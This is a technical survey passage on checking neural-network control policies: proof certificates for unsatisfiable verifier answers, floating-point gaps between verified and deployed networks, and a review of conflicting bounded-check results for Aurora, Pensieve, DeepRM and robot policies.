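In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A wrong UNSAT is therefore penalised only if another tool finds the violation. Outside the competition, there may be no other tool to reveal the error.

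### Proofs that a simple program can check

A solver can support an UNSAT answer with a proof that another program can check. For a satisfiable answer, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that the solution itself is the proof, since anyone can run it through the network. For an unsatisfiable answer, Marabou produces a *proof tree*. Each branching point is a case split on a ReLU unit, and each leaf contains the reason that case has no solution.

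The reasons rest on the *Farkas lemma*, a theorem about linear equations and inequalities. It states that if such a system has no solution, some weighted sum of its constraints gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The tree for the braking query at k = 5 has two leaves. Only d5 still needs checking, and only the third ReLU unit is undecided. Its input is z3 = 8 − d1 + 2·v1.

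- If the unit is inactive, z3 ≤ 0 and d5 = d1 − 4·v1 − 6. Adding the equations for z3 and d5 gives z3 + d5 = 2 − 2·v1. Since v1 ≤ 1, the right side is at least 0, and since z3 ≤ 0, so is d5.
- If the unit is active, d5 = d1 − 4·v1 − 6 + z3, which is 2 − 2·v1. This is also at least 0.

Both cases contradict d5 ≤ −1. The proof consists of the split and a few weights, such as the 2 that multiplies the bound on v1. Checking the proof does not require knowing how the solver found the split or the weights.

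Proof trees for real policies can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Unrolling a policy for k steps multiplies the number of neurons by k, so proofs for deep queries may be the hardest to store.

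The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. It computes with exact numbers, and they proved its central step, that if the weighted sum gives a contradiction, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved some of what is needed to certify the rest, including parts of the argument that the splits cover every case, but the full certification is unfinished. The new checker is slower than the original.

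A checked proof makes an UNSAT answer much more trustworthy. The solver is a large program tuned for speed, and a bug anywhere in it could produce a wrong answer. Once the proof has been checked, only the much smaller checker has to be correct. However, the proof covers only the query, which treats the policy network as a function of exact real numbers.

### The network that actually runs

A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the query. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used this difference to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. More careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help if the deployed network still rounds.

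Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier for image classifiers that computes with exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. It certifies that no image within a given distance of the original gets a different label. For three normally trained networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that violated such certificates, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary images found no such pairs at the distances used in practice.

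Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network, when run, labelled differently. For a network that classifies colour photographs, the certifier was wrong about at least 370 images, or 7.9% of those it had approved.

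The networks that Szász and colleagues used to mislead verifiers go further by including a hidden switch. One unit computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where there are too few digits to store 2^24 + 1. This unit can completely change the network's behaviour. One digit classifier was right 98.11% of the time in one precision and 0.11% in the other. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed both this switch and the hardest of three switches that react to the order in which the computer adds numbers.

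Both attacks require tampering with the weights. For a normally trained policy, Murray's first result suggests that rounding matters only when a run passes very close to a bad state. But those experiments concern single decisions, and in a run the error from one step carries over to the next. If the braking vehicle's speed is off by 0.001 in x7, its distance is off by 0.026 in x33.

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the network's outputs and to require that much extra margin before certifying anything. An unrolled query could make a similar allowance with a free variable for the rounding error in each action, like the one for the slope of the road. The braking query at k = 5 remains unsatisfiable for any error below 0.2 per action, which is far more than rounding could cause in such a small network. For a large policy, finding a reliable limit on the error is the harder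 part. Szász and colleagues add that the limit must account for the precision, rounding and order of operations on the machine that runs the network, which is realistic only if the machine always computes in the same way.

The most direct approach would be to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Tools for checking ordinary software can reason about floating-point numbers exactly, but they do badly on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers. On average the tools were right in 11% of cases and wrong in 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

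## What bounded checks of published agents found

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues became the first to apply this procedure in full to published agents. Their study is dated, since the agents are from 2016 to 2019 and solvers have improved a great deal since. It is still worth reviewing because later papers rechecked several of its answers and did not always get the same ones.

The three agents were DeepRM, a computing job scheduler with 20 neurons; Aurora, a congestion controller with 48; and Pensieve, a video streamer with 384. whiRL checked retrained versions in which Aurora used ReLUs and the other two made deterministic choices. It ran the Marabou solver on a single processor thread.

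| Requirement | Depth k | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora does not hold its rate forever on a good network | up to 10 | No violation | Seconds |
| Aurora eventually raises its rate on a good network | 2 | Violated | Seconds |
| Aurora lowers its rate under heavy loss | 1 | Violated | Seconds |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss | up to 8 | No violation | Seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to 6, hours for 7 and 8 |
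| The same requirement | 9 and 10 | No answer | Stopped after 24 hours |
| Pensieve does not stream a whole video at the lowest quality on a fast connection | 2 to 8 | Violated at each depth | Seconds at k = 2, about an hour at k = 8 |
| Pensieve does not keep choosing a higher quality on a slow connection | 2 to 8 | No violation | Seconds at k = 2, about an hour at k = 8 |
| DeepRM starts a job when the machines are half free and five small jobs are waiting | 1 | Holds | Several seconds |
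| DeepRM starts a large job when the machines are idle | 1 | Violated | Several seconds |
| DeepRM waits when the machines are full and five small jobs are waiting | 1 | Violated | Several seconds |
| DeepRM waits when the machines are full and five large jobs are waiting | 1 | Violated | Several seconds |

### Aurora

Aurora should slow down at once under heavy loss, meaning that at most half of the packets arrive throughout the ten-entry history while delays stay low. With one copy of the network, the solver found a history of high, fluctuating loss for which the output is 0, which leaves Aurora's rate unchanged.

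An output of exactly 0 is the mildest violation the query allows, and solvers often return such boundary cases, so the trace alone doesn't show how badly Aurora can fail. Yang and colleagues later searched for the highest output Aurora can produce under these conditions and found a value of about 86. Any positive output raises the sending rate, so Aurora can speed up while losing most of its packets.

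The violation at k = 2 under good network conditions is the loop mentioned earlier, in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate. In the lasso formula, k = 2 means that the second state equals the first. Because the history shifts by one entry per step, the two states can be equal only if all ten entries are identical. The loop is then a single state, like the braking vehicle standing at distance 6 with speed 0, and a one-step query restricted to constant histories would have found it. Eliyahu and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2019 checks by Kazak's group. However, their paper also uses "cycles of length 2" for histories that alternate between two values. If k = 2 means that here, the query did need two copies of the policy network.

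The requirement that Aurora eventually slow down under heavy loss is a better test of unrolling. At k = 8, an unsatisfiable answer rules out every loop of up to seven states in which the loss stays heavy and Aurora never slows down. It does not rule out longer loops or patterns of loss that never repeat exactly. The answer is compatible with the one-step failure, because Aurora could fail to slow down at one step and then slow down at the next. But a later recheck, described below, cast doubt on the answer.

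The requirement about holding the rate took seconds even at k = 10 on the same network, so depth alone does not explain the run times. The difference probably comes from the width of the input ranges. Under good network conditions, the latency gradient can vary by only 0.02 and the latency ratio by 0.01, and the sending ratio is fixed, so most ReLUs probably have a known phase. Under heavy loss, the sending ratio can be any value from 2 up, which leaves many more phases undecided.

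### Pensieve

Pensieve's failure lasts over several steps, so expressing it requires several copies of the network. At k = 8, the counterexample involves a 36-second video split into nine chunks. The first chunk has already arrived when the run starts, and Pensieve requests the other eight at the lowest resolution.

Whether staying at the lowest quality is a mistake depends on what counts as a fast connection. The query requires only that each chunk download in less than the four seconds it takes to play, and that the buffer hold at least four seconds of video. Zangooei and colleagues list Pensieve's two lowest bitrates as 300 and 750 kilobits per second. If a four-second chunk at the lowest bitrate takes 3.9 seconds to download, the connection runs at about 308 kilobits per second. A chunk at the next bitrate would then take almost ten seconds, and with four seconds in the buffer the video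 would freeze, so staying at the lowest quality would be correct. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples did justify a higher resolution, but the query's conditions do not guarantee this.

The solver found no violation of the opposite requirement, on slow connections, at any depth k from 2 to 8. For bounded liveness, an unsatisfiable result at one depth rules out violations at all greater depths, so if these queries differed only in k, the result at k = 2 already implied the others.

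Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the difference between the two results. It heavily penalises pauses in playback, which come from choosing too high a quality, and seems to give too little incentive to use spare bandwidth. They also checked Pensieve after each of ten training episodes and found that the behaviour that held in the end had appeared very early in training.

### DeepRM

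All four DeepRM queries are one-step checks. The published results list the first requirement as holding, but the accompanying explanation describes the scenario of the second, a single large job and idle machines. A later result, described below, suggests that the requirement number is right and the explanation is wrong.

The failure with idle machines is more serious than a single bad decision because the large job could stay in the queue indefinitely. In whiRL's transition relation, waiting leaves the queue unchanged and the idle machines idle. Unless another job arrives, the next state is the same, and a deterministic policy will wait again. The counterexample is therefore a lasso, even though the solver used only one copy of the network.

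The two failures with full machines may matter less in practice, because a simple rule outside the network could reject DeepRM's attempts to start a job for which there is no room.

Eliyahu and colleagues ask readers to take the failures "with a grain of salt" for three reasons. Some of the systems already have rules that override the network in situations where it might choose badly, and the queries omit these rules, though the user could add them to the transition relation. In addition, whiRL checked altered versions of the agents, and a different training set or a longer training run could change the answers.

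Five of the ten requirements concern single decisions, namely the four for DeepRM and Aurora's immediate response to heavy loss. The loop on a good network probably does too. Unrolling was necessary for Pensieve's two requirements and for Aurora's two other requirements about lasting behaviour.

### What whiRL 2.0 added

Later in 2021, Amir and colleagues checked the same agents again with whiRL 2.0, using induction queries to prove that requirements hold for runs of any length.

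The proof mentioned earlier, that DeepRM always prefers starting the second of five identical jobs to waiting, took a few seconds. It covers half-free machines with five small jobs, so it supports the reading that the first requirement holds. It also means that DeepRM never waits when the machines are full and the queue holds five identical jobs. It does not cover the case of idle machines with only one job waiting.

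For Pensieve, Amir and colleagues report a proof that it behaves properly on slow connections. The formal definition in their appendix is narrower than the original requirement in several ways:

- The original counts any resolution above the lowest as a failure. The proof only rules out the highest of six.
- The buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, and the last chunk had the second-lowest resolution.
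- All eight past download times are equal, and they take only the values 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 15 seconds.

The proof therefore does not cover a connection on which one chunk took five seconds and the next took six. It is also a one-step check, since it used k = 1, and it took about 20 minutes.

In the most ambitious result, at k = 5, the solver reported that no five consecutive states exist in which the loss stays heavy and Aurora never lowers its rate. If this is correct, Aurora must slow down at least once in every five decisions for as long as the heavy loss lasts. The result would also make all the earlier loop queries for this requirement unnecessary, because repeating any loop eventually gives a run of five states.

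That query took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer, whereas the loop query at k = 5 had taken minutes. The induction query has far more values for the solver to set. The first state contains 30 numbers and each of the other four states adds three new ones, for a total of 42. In a loop query, the last state must equal an earlier one, which removes 30 of the 42 and leaves 12.

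### Opposite answers about a good network

Amir and colleagues also report proving, in a few seconds at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate on a good network. But a few months earlier, Eliyahu and colleagues had refuted what looks like the same requirement, also at k = 2. Michael Schapira and Guy Katz worked on both papers.

The two queries have different forms, but this makes the conflict sharper. The earlier one looks for a loop in which the network stays good and the output is never positive:

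T(x1, x2) ∧ ¬G(x1) ∧ ¬G(x2) ∧ x2 = x1

The whiRL 2.0 query drops the last condition:

T(x1, x2) ∧ ¬G(x1) ∧ ¬G(x2)

Every solution of the first query also solves the second, so if both use the same policy network and the same definition of a good state, the second must be satisfiable whenever the first is. If the earlier loop alternates between two histories, the conflict remains, because its two states still satisfy the second query.

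The two papers define a good network the same way except for one detail. Eliyahu and colleagues allow latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01 and latency ratios up to 1.01. Amir and colleagues write ε in place of 0.01 and do not give its value for this proof. A smaller ε would admit fewer histories and could exclude the earlier counterexample. However, Amir and colleagues say they proved the requirement "as formulated in" the earlier paper, which suggests that they kept 0.01.

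Another possible explanation is that the two papers checked different networks. Eliyahu and colleagues give Aurora's size as 48 neurons in total, and Amir and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. These could be the same network or two trained separately. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to similar rewards and found that they responded differently to unfamiliar inputs, so one version could easily satisfy a requirement that another violates.

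A mistake in one of the queries would also explain the conflict. The appendix of the whiRL 2.0 paper lists the desired output (greater than 0) but not the negated condition that the solver should receive, so it doesn't show whether the negation was done correctly.

The whiRL 2.0 paper does not discuss the earlier refutation and says only that the first tool could not verify the requirement. Amir and colleagues also write there that earlier work had shown Aurora lowering its rate on an excellent network, and they compute a limit on how sharply it can do so. Such behavior is consistent with their proof only if Aurora raises its rate in at least one of any two consecutive states with good conditions. A varying history might allow this, but a constant history would not, since it can be its own successor.

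Evaluating the whiRL 2.0 network on the two states of the earlier counterexample could narrow down the explanation. If the output is positive in either state, the networks differ. If it is zero or negative in both, and the inputs lie within the chosen ε, the proof is wrong.

### A recheck with another tool

Yang and colleagues checked Aurora's four requirements with their own tool, Reinfier. Their results matched those of the original whiRL paper on three. The fourth requirement is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. Reinfier found a violation of it, whereas the first whiRL had found none up to k = 8 and whiRL 2.0 had reported a proof that it holds.

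Yang and colleagues write that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake in their papers after hearing about this. They attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the requirement. The unsatisfiable answers up to k = 8 and the proof at k = 5 should therefore not count as evidence about Aurora. The run times still give a rough idea of how long queries of this size take, although the correct query could have been easier or harder to solve.

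The violation Reinfier reported is weaker evidence than the admission. Reinfier counts a run as a violation if no state repeats and none is good, and it begins at k = 1, where a run has only one state. Nothing can repeat in such a run, so a single state in which Aurora fails to slow down counts as a violation. At this depth, Reinfier checks whether Aurora slows down immediately rather than eventually, and the immediate requirement was already known to fail.

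The thresholds that Yang and colleagues report fit this explanation. They searched for the sending ratio above which each of the two requirements holds, and got 50.11 for both, even though they describe the immediate requirement as stricter. If Reinfier had tested lasting behaviour, one would expect the requirement that allows more time to hold at a lower ratio.

For the same reason, Reinfier cannot settle the dispute about good network conditions. It reports that Aurora violates the requirement to raise its rate eventually, which agrees with Eliyahu and colleagues. But a single bad state would be enough for Reinfier to report a violation, and the whiRL 2.0 proof rules out only two bad states in a row. Yang and colleagues list the whiRL result for this requirement as a violation and don't mention that whiRL 2.0 reported the opposite.

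### Choosing among robot policies

Amir, Corsi and their co-authors used bounded checks to compare 780 policies for the Turtlebot, each with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. All had reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. At k = 1, 752 of them could drive into an obstacle while another direction was free. At k = 2, 619 could get stuck turning right and left forever, and at k = 12, some could keep turning in full circles. Only two policies passed all the checks, both trained with PPO, one of the three training algorithms in the study. The one-step queries usually took seconds, the two-step queries minutes and the 12-step queries hours. About 29% of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour limit. A faster search that follows the network's gradients found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, so some unsafe policies would have passed if it had been the only check. However,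 the collision queries let the seven distance readings vary independently, so a violation shows that a policy can fail in some scene but doesn't measure how often it will.

### More recent checks

Some recent work on the same agents avoids unrolling. In 2026, Zangooei and colleagues ran paired queries on Pensieve and Aurora. These queries do not follow a trajectory, so the counterexamples can contain histories that rarely or never occur. Marzari and colleagues describe a different difficulty for methods that compute reachable states over many steps: the sets enclosing those states become looser as the run gets longer, and splitting them into smaller pieces to compensate takes more computation.

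In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues checked a spacecraft-landing policy over ten transitions in under 25 minutes. The policy amounts to 640 recurrent units across the ten decisions. Pensieve at k = 8 had 3,072 neurons and took about an hour, so here too the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty.

Yang and colleagues checked a larger controller, with three layers of 200 units. Its task, called Tora, is to steady a cart that is attached to a wall by a spring and has a rotating arm inside. The system must always stay within a safe region. For requirements over several steps, Reinfier can either unroll the network or use Verisig, a tool that computes reachable states.

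After ordinary training, the controller violated the requirement. Yang and colleagues then trained another with their method, which checks the policy repeatedly during training and adjusts the reward when it finds a violation. This second controller met the requirement. Both controllers had an average reward of −50.00 over 100 test episodes, with no variation between episodes, so comparing their rewards would not have revealed the violation.
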